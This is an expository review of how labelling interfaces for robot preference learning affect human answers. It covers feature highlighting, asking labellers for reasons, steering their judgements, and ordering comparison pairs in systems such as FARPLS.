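With these methods, most of the FARPLS display could work for a real arm. The weakest part would be the collision buttons, and collisions matter most to labellers who put safety first. A button for a collision that didn't happen wastes a few seconds of the labeller's time. A missing button could be worse, because a labeller used to the buttons may stop looking for collisions themselves. Labelling doubtful cases "possible collision" would help with false buttons but not with missing ones.

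### Who should choose what to highlight

People who used FARPLS wanted more control over the display. Some asked to see the complete list of features and keyframes and choose which ones to compare. Some thought the interface should always show features that aren't visible in the video, such as force. Others wanted written definitions of the features, because the study's host had explained them out loud.

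One participant asked for a way to grade collisions, since some are harmless and others could cause serious damage. Lyu and colleagues suggest using the force of the collision, which would be easy in their simulator. On a real robot, *Robot Learning with Visual Predicted Force* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) estimates force from camera images of a soft gripper bending, after training on calibration data. This method could grade how hard the gripper squeezes or bumps into things, but probably not the force of one can knocking over another.

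Lyu and colleagues let the system choose the feature because space was limited and they assumed that an outlier is distinctive enough to deserve attention. They also argue against leaving the choice to labellers, who may have a biased view or not know which features matter to them, especially at the beginning. Most users of the plain interface hadn't thought about power usage, so they probably wouldn't have asked for a chart of it. But a menu listing all eleven features would remind them of it, even if they never opened the chart. Lyu and colleagues suggest that future work try sharing the choice between the user and the system. One simple version would always show force and power, let the labeller pin any other feature, and add an outlier only when it passed some threshold.

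An interface could also choose what to highlight based on the robot's own uncertainty. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that uses a person's demonstrations to work out which features the person taught poorly. The system then asks about pairs of behaviours that differ on those features, and a sentence before the questions names the feature to focus on. In a study with 12 people, naming the feature made the learned reward more accurate and the work feel less demanding.

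However, the experimenters had told the participants the goals and given the system the correct list of poorly taught features. The result shows that people can give more useful answers when they know which feature is in question, but not that software would pick the right one. Some participants also felt constrained. P11 wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and P8 preferred to balance the features without help.

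Merker and colleagues' simulations suggest that focusing a person's attention on one feature can harm learning. When only one feature was uncertain and the simulated person attended only to it, the learned reward improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers contained no information about how to weigh that feature against the rest. FARPLS users are less likely to have this problem because they see both videos in full and set their own priorities. But a FARPLS chart shows only one feature of each trajectory, so if a robot is both unusually fast and unusually close to the edge, the labeller will see a chart for only one of these.

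## Asking which feature mattered and telling people where to look

A FARPLS chart may alert a labeller that the robot carried its can very close to the table edge in one run. If the labeller then picks the other run, the choice alone doesn't show whether the edge was the reason or the labeller just liked the smoother movement. Some interfaces therefore ask for the reason along with the choice. Others tell people which feature to judge before they answer, so that the robot can link the answer to that feature.

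### What a reason adds to a choice

A choice between two trajectories gives the robot at most one bit of information, which is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the robot is considering 1,000 equally plausible reward functions. Each answer can at best rule out half of those that remain, so the robot needs about ten perfectly chosen questions, all answered reliably, to find the right one. Most answers give less than a bit. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, where the reward model assigned trajectory $A$ a 73 per cent chance, the answer would provide at most 0.84 bits because the robot could already partly predict it.

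A single choice also hides trade-offs. Tien, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Robot Behavior via Comparative Language Feedback*, give the example of a robot that moves quickly past fragile objects and one that moves slowly but keeps well away from them. Someone who wants both speed and distance has to pick one robot, and the label doesn't record that they liked something about each.

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) asked people to compare options and say which feature was most responsible for each preference. Their robot was a simulated car with seven features, such as speed, distance from other cars and position in the lane. Picking one of seven features can provide up to 2.8 bits of information beyond the comparison itself.

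To learn from the reason, the robot needs a formula for how people pick one. Basu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features. If $\theta_f$ is the person's weight on feature $f$, and $\Delta_f$ is the difference between the two trajectories on that feature, the probability that the person names $f$ is

$$P(f) = \frac{e^{\beta \lvert \theta_f \Delta_f \rvert}}{\sum_i e^{\beta \lvert \theta_i \Delta_i \rvert}}$$

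where $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick the right feature, with 0 meaning at random. People are likely to name a feature if they care about it and the two trajectories differ a lot on it. (The paper's first version of the formula takes the absolute value of the difference but not of the weight, which would make people least likely to name the thing they most disliked. The version that the researchers fitted to real answers uses the whole product, as here.)

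Suppose car B keeps further from other cars than car A and also stays closer to the centre of its lane, by one unit each. The robot has two theories about the person, and $\beta$ is 1:

| | Theory 1: weight 2 on distance, 0 on lane | Theory 2: weight 0 on distance, 2 on lane |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the person chooses B | 88% | 88% |
| Chance that the person names distance | 88% | 12% |

Choosing B does not distinguish the two theories. If the person adds that distance was the reason, theory 1 becomes more than seven times as likely as theory 2. The robot updates every set of weights it is considering in this way, multiplying each set's plausibility by the probability of the answer under that set. The method treats the choice and the reason as independent once the weights are fixed, so someone who picks the wrong video by mistake can still give a useful reason.

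In simulations with 20 different sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, the robot learned significantly faster with reasons than without. When the simulated people gave worse reasons than the robot expected, its performance fell towards the level it reached with comparisons alone, but not below it.

Ten students then taught the simulated car, answering 20 questions with reasons and 20 without. In ten new traffic scenes, each student chose between the two cars that had learned from their own answers, and they picked the one trained with reasons 74 per cent of the time. The study didn't hold the time spent equal, and Basu and colleagues don't report how long the reasons took. The students might have answered more plain comparisons in the same time and taught the car just as well.

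Asking for a reason seems to have improved the choices too. In a pilot with a few people, the fitted reliability of their choices was 5.65 when they also gave reasons and 1.6 when they didn't. If two trajectories differ in reward by 0.5, these values correspond to picking the better one 94 per cent of the time with reasons and 69 per cent without. Having to explain a choice may make people look harder. But the two methods also selected different questions. The one that asked for reasons tended to select pairs that differed on very few features, which may be easier to judge.

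People can't always say why they preferred something, so Basu and colleagues tried letting them answer "I don't know". In a simulation with one set of true weights, the robot put a probability of 0.8 on weights close to the true ones after 40 questions, against 0.6 when people had to give a reason every time. Adding a rule to the robot's model for predicting when people would skip the question lowered the probability to 0.23, about as bad as never asking for reasons. The researchers had expected a further improvement, and suspect that the rule interacts badly with the way the robot selects questions. The practical lesson for interface designers is to offer an "I don't know" button and treat a skipped reason as missing data.

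### What a reason costs the labeller

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested two ways of collecting people's reasons for choosing between mushrooms and between airline flights. The first asks for a separate preference on every feature, such as which mushroom has the better size and which has the better colour. The second also asks people to describe in words what mattered, and assumes that anything they leave out didn't matter for that pair.

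That assumption lets the computer create extra training data. Suppose mushroom A has the feature values (0, 1) and mushroom B has (10, 2), and a person prefers A because of the first feature. Then they should also prefer (0, 2) to (10, 1), where the mushrooms have swapped values on the second feature. The computer adds every such swap to the dataset. If mushrooms have six features and the person mentions two, one answer produces up to 15 extra pairs.

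To check how much effort each kind of question took, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online and had each judge 30 pairs of mushrooms, with 12 people on each kind of question. The rewards learned from the full version were more accurate than those learned from choices alone, especially when few features mattered. People who compared every feature found the work harder and more frustrating than people who only picked a mushroom, and took longer over it. People who also described what mattered did not find the work significantly harder or more frustrating than those who only picked, and did not take significantly longer.

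This is encouraging but a bit odd, because as Peng and colleagues describe the questions, the third group did everything the second group did and also wrote a description, yet apparently found it less work. With 12 people in each group, the difference may come from who happened to be in each. A test of this size would also reliably detect only a large increase in effort, of about one standard deviation. The participants were also applying reward functions that the researchers had taught them, which probably makes it easier to say what mattered than it would be if they were judging by their own taste.

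Swapping the values of features that labellers don't mention would be riskier for robot videos. The 12 labellers in the first FARPLS study named fewer criteria when asked directly than they mentioned while reviewing their choices, and swapping would treat each omission as evidence that the feature didn't matter. If a labeller missed a collision and so didn't mention it, the computer could produce a batch of pairs in which the collision moves to the other run and the preference stays the same. Peng and colleagues limit such errors somewhat by swapping only the values in the pair at hand, without assuming that the feature never matters.

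Both kinds of question also need a list of features that people can understand. Letting labellers describe whatever they notice in their own words may avoid the need for such a list. Tien and colleagues trained a network on 19,110 pairs of simulated trajectories, each with sentences describing how the two differed. The network maps a comment such as "move faster" to a direction in which a trajectory can change. In a follow-up, *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), people scored the results of learning from language 23.9 per cent higher on average than those of ordinary preference learning, and the method was 11.3 per cent more time-efficient.

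### Finding the features that earlier teaching left unclear

An interface can also establish the reason for a person's answer in advance by naming the feature in question, as Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) do in *Robots That Know What to Ask*. Their robot first uses a method from an earlier paper to work out which features are unclear. They explain that this is difficult because indifference to a feature and inattention to it look the same to an observer.

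Suppose someone guides a robot arm through carrying a mug of coffee several times. They hold the mug upright every time, but they pass 10 cm from a laptop on one run and 40 cm from it on the next. They obviously controlled the tilt. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the mug to think about it. In one model, each feature has a weight $\theta_i$ (how much the person cares) and an attention value $\beta_i$, and the demonstrations depend only on the product $\beta_i\theta_i$. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstrations are equally likely for every value of $\theta_i$, so the robot has to ask the person how much they care about that feature.

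The computer chooses what to ask about in four steps:

1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations.
2. It compares this variation with simulations in which a robot was optimising the feature and others in which it wasn't. This is necessary because a spread that is large for one feature may be ordinary for another.
3. It uses a language model to judge which features a typical person would care about, so that the robot doesn't ask about its distance from an apple.
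4. It picks the set of unclear features that best explains the variation, given the language model's judgement.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot named these features and requested more demonstrations. The October 2026 system asks for pairwise comparisons instead, because the person has already struggled to demonstrate the feature.

The robot uses the results of the four steps to adjust its starting belief about the feature weights, which is a multivariate normal distribution. It keeps the estimate for features that were clear from the demonstrations. For unclear features, it discards the estimate and starts with a flat distribution. For irrelevant ones, it uses a distribution centred on zero, which is narrower when the language model is more confident. A standard rule for picking informative questions will then mostly choose pairs that differ on the unclear features, because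 the robot has little left to learn about the others.

### Why ignored features drop out

When the interface asks a person to focus on one feature, the robot's model of the answers has to allow for it. Merker and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each feature $l$ an attention value $\beta_l$ alongside its weight $w_l$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)}}{e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(A)} + e^{\sum_l \beta_l w_l \phi_l(B)}}$$

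Here $\phi_l(A)$ is the total of feature $l$ over trajectory $A$. Without an instruction, every $\beta_l$ has the same positive value $\beta_0$. An instruction sets $\beta_l$ to zero for every feature it doesn't name. A feature with $\beta_l = 0$ adds nothing to either sum, so the probability doesn't depend on its weight, and the answer can't change the robot's belief about that weight.

This calculation is right if people do as they are asked. Suppose a person's true weights are 0.6 for distance from the laptop and 0.7 for keeping the mug upright. Trajectory A is one unit better on laptop distance, trajectory B is one unit better on uprightness, and $\beta_0$ is 5.

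| What the person considers | Reward gap in favour of A | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Both features | 5 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −0.5 | 38% |
| Only the laptop | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | 95% |

Someone who follows the instruction nearly always chooses A, and the robot correctly learns that they want the mug away from the laptop. Someone who keeps weighing both features chooses B 62 per cent of the time, and the robot takes each B as evidence that they want the mug closer to the laptop.

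The formula also doesn't discourage such pairs. Once the attention value for uprightness is zero, a pair counts as equally informative whether the two mugs tilt by the same amount or one spills. A simple protection would be to prefer pairs that are similar on everything except the named feature.

### The simulation and the user study

Merker and colleagues tested the corrected starting belief in two simulated scenes, one with a coffee mug and one with a sharp utensil near a stove. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that taught one or two of the important features badly. Across all 20 combinations of scene and badly taught features, the corrected belief led to 13.0 per cent more reward than standard active preference learning after five questions, and 11.3 per cent more after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 per cent, was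 for one combination after four questions.

When the method wrongly labels a well-taught feature as unclear, it discards a good estimate and starts at a disadvantage. Telling the simulated person which feature to focus on also had mixed results. With one unclear feature, performance peaked early and then declined. The model limits the overall size of the weights, so as the named feature's weight grew, the others had to shrink, and the person's answers could not restore them.

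Twelve people then took part in a within-subjects 2×2 study using the coffee scene. The two factors were whether the robot's starting belief was corrected and whether the interface named the unclear feature. Each person worked under all four combinations, which removes differences between people from the comparison. Under each combination, they answered ten questions in a task where the demonstrations had left distance from the laptop unclear, and ten in a task where distance from a person was unclear.

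Asking which feature mattered and telling people where to look each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each). Each helped by about the same amount on its own, and together they helped by more than the sum of their separate effects (positive interaction, p = 0.002). This makes sense because a question about the laptop is most useful when the person knows it's about the laptop.

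| Starting belief | Interface named the feature? | Workload (0 to 100) | Average rank (1 = most preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | No | 24.7 | 2.75 |
| Corrected | No | 25.1 | 3.00 |
| Uncorrected | Yes | 17.6 | 2.17 |
| Corrected | Yes | 17.2 | 2.08 |

Naming the feature significantly reduced workload, measured as the average of six ratings on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task was. Correcting the starting belief had no effect on workload. When the interface named the feature, people also found the questions easier and better understood their purpose. They didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four versions didn't differ significantly.

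The people gained more from focusing than the simulated person did. In simulation, adding an instruction to the uncorrected robot made it plateau below the same robot without one, but in the study it clearly helped. The simulated person attends to everything perfectly unless the instruction stops them, so they have nothing to gain from it. Real people probably weren't attending to everything in the first place. (The study also stopped at ten questions, which may have been too early for the disadvantages to appear.)

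An earlier group of 12 had corrected the robot by physically guiding its arm. Their rating for physical demand was 31.7, compared with 3.8 for people answering comparisons with the feature named. Excluding physical demand, the two groups' workloads were about the same (22.7 and 20.1), so there is no good evidence that comparisons reduced mental effort.

The experimenters set the goals and showed people three good trajectories before each condition, so a "more accurate" reward here means one closer to the experimenters' weights. The study can't show whether telling people to focus on the laptop reveals their own view of it or makes them care about it more.

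### Changing answers with numbers, training and wording

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, deliberately tried to influence labellers. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family that includes preference learning for robots.) They note that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People may instead judge by regret, which is how much worse the robot's decisions were than the best ones available.

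The experiments used a game in which a vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Suppose the goal is six moves away. In one clip, the vehicle moves three steps towards it, for a total of −3. In the other, it moves three steps the wrong way and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. From there it needs nine more moves to reach the goal, so it will finish with 40 points, compared with 44 for the vehicle in the first clip. The second clip therefore has a regret of 4 and the first has none, so someone judging by regret would choose the first clip even though the second has the higher reward.

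Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of getting people to judge by total reward or by regret. They showed the relevant measure beside each clip, trained people to calculate it, or reworded the question. The reworded question asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to favour total reward, or which path "reflects better decision-making" to favour regret. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" in most of the experiments.

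| Method | People per group | Answers moved towards total reward? | Answers moved towards regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the number | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Slightly (p < 0.05) | Not significantly |

Showing the number on the screen shifted people's answers, even though the researchers never told them to use it. This method isn't practical for real labelling, because calculating the number requires the true reward that the robot is trying to learn.

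Training people is practical, but it carried over to the new game only for total reward. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game made people tired. Participants taught regret reported significantly more trouble focusing and following the method than those taught to add up rewards. They also had less room to improve, since untrained people's answers were already closer to regret than to total reward. Asking people to judge decisions by intuition might work better than teaching them arithmetic, but the researchers didn't test this.

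Steering people's answers towards a standard usually improved the reward function that the computer learned, as long as the computer assumed the same standard. One exception was training people on total reward in the original game, which produced poor reward functions even though the answers fitted the formula better. Rewording the question can also shift answers in an unintended direction. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to focus people on where the vehicle was likely to end up, but the answers moved significantly towards regret.

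Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that their methods change how people express preferences, not the underlying reward. That is reasonable in their game, because everyone learned the scoring rules beforehand and had no private opinion about the value of a coin. It is harder to assume this when people judge how much a robot's smoothness matters to them, because they may still be forming that preference as they answer.

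### The reward as a tiebreaker

Some interfaces show people a score without intending to influence them. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) asked five volunteers to compare clips of a simulated arm opening a window, and displayed each clip's total reward above the video. They wanted the volunteers to avoid ties, and offered the number as a reference for when the volunteers couldn't decide.

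Cao and colleagues argue that showing people the score doesn't make them copy it. In their example comparisons, most labellers preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. This shows that people can overrule the score when they see a clear difference, but not whether they do so on close pairs, where the score was meant to help. If the volunteers couldn't separate one pair in five, up to 80 of the 400 labels in a run might have come from the benchmark's own reward. The study had no group that worked without the score, so its effect is unknown.

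Other interfaces do not show labellers the reward. Kompatscher and colleagues colour the robot's behaviours by true reward in an illustration for readers, but not in the labelling interface, because the true reward is unknown in real use. An interface could show the reward model's current estimate instead. However, if a labeller used it to break ties, the model would be trained on its own estimates as if they were human judgements, and would become more confident without having learned anything.

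### Does a display reveal a preference or change it?

One view is that highlighting gives people information they missed. Someone who would never knowingly choose a run with a dangerous collision may choose one if they don't notice the collision, and pointing it out brings their answer closer to what they want. People can also be wrong about their preferences before they see the options. Basu and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which people thought they wanted a self-driving car to drive like them but actually preferred a more cautious one.

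The opposing view is that highlighting replaces the person's weighting with the designer's. The designer decides which features to measure and chart, and a labeller may reasonably conclude that the charted features are supposed to matter. The number in the Hatgis-Kessell experiments affected answers without any instruction. If the display makes everyone care more about path length, the labels will become more consistent and the reward model will fit them better, which would look like an improvement by most usual measures.

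Both effects are probably real, and the balance between them should depend on what the person already knows. A chart of contact force mostly gives people new information, since they can't see force in a video, while a chart of speed mostly adds emphasis when one arm is plainly faster than the other. Designers should therefore be more careful about highlighting features that people can already see.

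To separate the effects, an experimenter could remove the ignorance first. Participants would judge by their own taste, with no taught reward. Before answering, they would see a plain table with every feature of both trajectories, and a short quiz would check that they had taken it in. The interface would then highlight one feature, picked at random, on half of the pairs. The highlight would contain no new information, so it could only work by emphasis. The experimenter would fit the reward gap as

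$$\hat R(A) - \hat R(B) = \sum_l w_l\,(1 + \delta h_l)\,\big(\phi_l(A) - \phi_l(B)\big)$$

where $h_l$ is 1 if the interface highlighted feature $l$ and 0 otherwise. The number $\delta$ is the extra weight that a feature gains from the highlight alone. If highlighting only corrects ignorance, $\delta$ should be close to zero here, but highlights should still change the answers of a second group who see the videos without the table. If $\delta$ is well above zero, the display is changing how people weigh things they already know.

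This study wouldn't need to be huge. Suppose the highlight raises the share of people choosing the run that is better on the highlighted feature from 50 to 60 per cent. Detecting this reliably would take about 390 answers with the highlight and 390 without, or 22 people judging 36 pairs each. In practice it would take somewhat more answers, because those from the same person tend to be alike.

A positive $\delta$ wouldn't prove that the highlight did harm, since people might be glad that it drew their attention to something. To find out, the experimenter could train one robot on the highlighted labels and another on the plain ones. Some weeks later, the same people could see all the information with nothing highlighted and say which robot they would rather have. The students who took part in Basu and colleagues' experiment made a similar choice between two trained cars, but in the same study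 as the teaching, when the list of features was still fresh in their minds.

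## Ordering comparisons by familiarity, difficulty and disagreement

A chart or a replay button helps a labeller judge the current pair, but the pairs they have already seen affect the standard they use. Suppose a labeller changes a rule after seeing one video, as P05 did with collisions in the first FARPLS study. They will have given 29 answers under the old rule if that video appears in the thirtieth pair, but only three if it appears in the fourth.

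Participants in that study found similar trajectories hard to compare before they had settled on criteria, and wanted to begin with pairs that clearly differed. Lyu and colleagues therefore designed FARPLS to show distinct trajectories first and similar ones after the labeller has seen a wider range of behaviour. To do this, the server needs a measure of how alike two trajectories are and a rule for choosing the next pair.

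### Measuring how alike two trajectories are

FARPLS describes each trajectory with three time series, one per criterion. At each step of the recording, the safety series has seven numbers: the collision count, the can's distance from each of the four table edges, its height above the table, and the contact force. The efficiency series has the gripper's speed, the positions of the gripper and the can, and the total joint rotation so far. The task quality series has running averages of the two smoothness measures, plus the orientation and grasp position.

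Two robots rarely do the same thing at the same moment, so subtracting one series from the other step by step would exaggerate the difference between them. Suppose two arms lift a can in the same way, but arm A starts one step later. The heights of the cans in centimetres are:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm A | 0 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Arm B | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The step-by-step differences add up to 20. FARPLS uses dynamic time warping, which lets one step match several steps in the other series, as long as the order stays the same and every step has a match. A's first two steps both match B's first step, A's third matches B's second, and A's fourth matches B's last two. The matched heights are all equal, so the distance is 0.

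The computer finds the cheapest matching by extending shorter ones:

$$C(m,n) = d(a_m, b_n) + \min\{C(m-1,n),\ C(m,n-1),\ C(m-1,n-1)\}$$

Here $d(a_m, b_n)$ is the difference between step $m$ of one series and step $n$ of the other, and $C(m,n)$ is the smallest total difference from matching the steps up to and including those two. The distance between the trajectories is the value of $C$ at their final steps.

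The stretching can hide differences people care about. If one arm follows another's path at half the speed, their positions and total joint rotation match almost perfectly. None of the series includes duration, so in the efficiency series the slowness affects only the speed values.

Doing this for every pair of trajectories gives a matrix of distances for each criterion. FARPLS combines the three matrices into a weighted average:

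$$D = \frac{w_s D_{\text{safety}} + w_e D_{\text{efficiency}} + w_t D_{\text{task quality}}}{w_s + w_e + w_t}$$

Lyu and colleagues set the three weights equal, and suggest that designers could raise one to give that criterion priority. But equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. If two trajectories are 600 apart on safety, 30 on efficiency and 12 on task quality, safety accounts for 93 per cent of the average. This could easily happen, because the series mix units. A difference of 10 newtons in contact force is numerically 100 times as large as a difference of 0.1 metres in edge distance. Lyu and colleagues don't mention rescaling the series, although they do rescale the feature values they use to rank pairs. If force does dominate, the clusters will mostly reflect how hard the gripper pressed on things.

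A clustering algorithm then groups the trajectories that are close together in $D$. Ideally each cluster contains one kind of run, such as fast runs that pass near the table edge. Lyu and colleagues don't name the algorithm or say how many clusters it made from the 30 trajectories in their user study.

### Six metrics and two stages

FARPLS uses six metrics to decide which pair a labeller should see next. It stores each answer as 0, 0.5 or 1, with 0.5 for a tie, and measures disagreement as the variance of these scores.

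| Metric | What it measures | Raises priority when |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster coverage | How much of each trajectory's cluster the labeller has seen | Low |
| Combination familiarity | The share of pairs joining the same two clusters that the labeller has judged | Low |
| Pair similarity | The distance between the two trajectories' rescaled feature values | High |
| Pair disagreement | The variance of all labellers' answers to this pair | High |
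| Cluster disagreement | The variance of all labellers' answers to every pair joining the same two clusters | High |
| Label skewness | The number of people who have labelled this pair | Low |

The name "pair similarity" is misleading because the metric is a distance, so a high value means that the two trajectories are different. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the name alone might show every labeller near-identical videos first.

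The metrics have different units, so the server replaces each value with its rank among the candidate pairs. The pair that most deserves attention on a metric gets the highest rank score, and the server averages each pair's scores across the metrics.

In the first stage, while the labeller still has clusters to see, the server considers only pairs in which both trajectories come from unseen clusters, and ranks them on the other five metrics. Each question therefore introduces up to two new clusters, so eight clusters could take as few as four questions. With nine clusters, four such questions would leave one cluster unseen, and the labeller would then have to compare two similar trajectories from it. If that cluster has only one trajectory, no pair qualifies. Accepting pairs with at least one unseen cluster would solve this.

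In the second stage, the server takes the pairs with the fewest labels and ranks them on the other five metrics. No metric or rule explicitly increases the difficulty of the pairs as the session goes on. Similar pairs come up when the distinct ones run out, or when familiarity or disagreement outweighs distance.

### A worked example

Suppose a labeller has seen every cluster, and two pairs each have five answers from other people. Pair A is distinct, unfamiliar and undisputed. Pair B is similar, familiar and disputed, with the answers 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean of B's answers is 0.6, so the variance is

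$$\frac{3 \times (1-0.6)^2 + 2 \times (0-0.6)^2}{5} = 0.24$$

With only two candidates, the pair that does better on a metric scores 2 and the other scores 1. (All values except the variance of 0.24 are invented.)

| Metric | Pair A | Pair B | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster coverage | 10% | 60% | 2 | 1 |
| Combination familiarity | 0% | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Distance between features | 6.0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
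| Pair disagreement | 0 | 0.24 | 1 | 2 |
| Cluster disagreement | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | | | 1.6 | 1.4 |

A leads on three of the five metrics, so the labeller sees it first. If the same choice comes up later, when the labeller is equally familiar with the clusters in both pairs, A and B tie on coverage and familiarity, scoring 1.5 each on both metrics. B leads on two of the remaining three, so its average rises to 1.6, A's falls to 1.4, and the labeller sees B first.

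With more candidate pairs, how far one pair ranks ahead of another on a metric also matters. Among 100 pairs, ranking 90 places ahead on one metric outweighs ranking 20 places behind on each of the other four.

### Where the ranking can go wrong

Two trajectories that are far apart can be harder to compare than two that are close together. Suppose one run is three standard deviations faster than another but also passes three standard deviations closer to the table edge. Their distance is $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$, yet someone who cares equally about speed and edge distance would find it hard to choose. Two runs that differ only in that one knocks over a can might be only 3 apart, but anyone who sees the knock and puts safety first can choose immediately. FARPLS would treat the first comparison as easier because its distance is larger.

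Disagreement, such as the answers 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, could also come from either guessing or real differences in taste. If people are guessing, a chart or a keyframe would help more than asking one more person, which mostly adds another guess. If their tastes differ, the next answer gives information about that person's taste, but a single reward model will average it with the others.

The variance misses some hard pairs. If all five labellers call a pair a tie, every score is 0.5 and the variance is zero, just as it is when everyone picks the same video. If a pair has only two answers and both were guesses between the videos, they will match half the time, and the variance will again be zero.

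Cluster disagreement also pools answers about different pairs, so even a single labeller with perfectly stable preferences can produce a high value by preferring cluster 1's run in one pair and cluster 2's in another.

Other signals might help identify difficult pairs. In *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?*, Räbiger, Saygın and Spiliopoulou (2018) scored the difficulty of tweets by adding together how far people agreed on the label, how certain a simple predictor was about it, and how quickly people answered. Response time may not add much, though. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), people took almost the same time to label tweets on which they all agreed as tweets on which they all differed. For robot videos, how often people replay a moment might be a better sign of difficulty.

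The first labeller starts with no disagreement data. In the user study, the 21 people who used FARPLS gave 2,205 answers to 435 pairs, or about five per pair. A pair needs two answers before its variance can rise above zero, and the second stage doesn't ask for a third answer on any pair until the other available pairs have two. Apart from a few first-stage questions, pair disagreement therefore couldn't affect the order until the group had given about 870 answers, or 39 per cent of the total.

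Preferring pairs with few labels can also conflict with showing easy pairs first. If participants worked one after another, the first would get many of the most distinct pairs, and the fourth would get mostly what remained, including many of the most similar ones. Some people would then have an easier set than others, instead of each progressing from distinct pairs to similar ones. A looser rule, such as allowing any pair within one label of the minimum, would leave more pairs to choose from.

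Lyu and colleagues didn't tune the weights of the metrics. An equal average gives the labeller's familiarity with the clusters and disagreement each twice the weight of distance. None of the six metrics measures how much an answer would teach the robot, though they suggest adding one that does. They also didn't test any of the metrics separately, and their user study introduced the new order together with the charts, keyframes and feedback messages, so any benefit from the order can't be separated from the benefits of the other changes.

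### Does it help to start with easy questions?

The best direct evidence comes from text labelling. *Annotation Curricula to Implicitly Train Non-Expert Annotators* (Lee, Klie and Gurevych, 2022) tested whether people learn a labelling task better if the easy items come first. Forty volunteers read tweets about Covid-19 and picked which of six misconceptions each one expressed. The researchers controlled the difficulty by changing how many of the five wrong options resembled the right one. Everyone labelled the same ten tweets first, and then four groups of ten labelled the same 50 tweets in different orders.

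| Order | Average time per tweet | Median time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 27.3 s | 18.2 s | 84.7% |
| Easy first, by a language model's estimate | 23.2 s | 18.6 s | 83.6% |
| Personalised, by predicted answering time | 26.4 s | 20.7 s | 83.6% |
| Easy first, by the designed difficulty | 21.2 s | 18.0 s | 85.6% |

Both easy-first orders were significantly faster on average than the random order, while accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The median times were almost the same in all three groups, so the time saved came from having fewer very slow answers. The evidence is also weaker than the p-values suggest, because the significance tests assume independent answers, but each group's 500 answers came from only ten people.

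Lee and colleagues estimate that a good order saved each person about 8 to 13 minutes, but the averages in the table imply about five minutes at most. The averages cap each answer at 156 seconds, while the totals behind the larger estimate apparently include the full length of a few very long pauses, which were most common in the random group.

The personalised order, the closest of the four to FARPLS, was no better than a random order. It trained a model on each person's answering times and then picked the tweet that the model expected them to answer fastest, but the model had too little data to predict this well. Its order had almost no correlation with the designed difficulty (0.005), while the language model's fixed estimate had a correlation of 0.22. In simulations on existing datasets, such models consistently beat the fixed estimate only after 100 to 500 items. FARPLS avoids part of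 this problem because its coverage and familiarity metrics are simple counts that work from the first question, but its disagreement metrics also need answers to accumulate before they work well.

Lee and colleagues note that an easy-first order doesn't account for boredom, and they suggest that varied difficulty might keep people motivated. With this order, people who label only part of a large pool may also never reach the hard items. A reward model trained on their labels would learn mostly from large differences, but some finer trade-offs appear only in similar pairs.

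FARPLS users said in interviews that easy and hard pairs were mixed throughout the session, and that this made the workload more manageable and the task more engaging. Lyu and colleagues had set out to build a steady progression instead, so these comments are weak evidence for putting the easy pairs first.

### The first few dozen answers

*How do annotators label short texts?* (2018), by the same three researchers who scored the difficulty of tweets, reports that people label tweets in two phases. They first form an idea of what makes a tweet positive or negative, then mostly apply it, refining it as they go. The time they spend on each tweet drops along the way.

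Räbiger and colleagues estimated that the early phase lasts about 25 tweets, using labels from 44 students in Germany and Turkey. They trained small predictors on each student's labels for either easy or difficult tweets and checked which predicted the student's remaining labels better. For the first 25 tweets, the predictors trained on easy tweets did better in 13 of 54 set-ups, and most set-ups were ties. For the next 25, they did better in 36. The researchers suspect that early labels are so noisy that it hardly matters whether the tweet is easy.

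The evidence is indirect, and part of the tweet study's difficulty score came from the certainty of the same kind of predictor, which favours the easy tweets. Still, 25 of the 105 pairs in the FARPLS study would be almost a quarter of a person's answers. If people go through a similar early phase with robot videos, a tool could treat their first answers as practice, or ask about those pairs again at the end.

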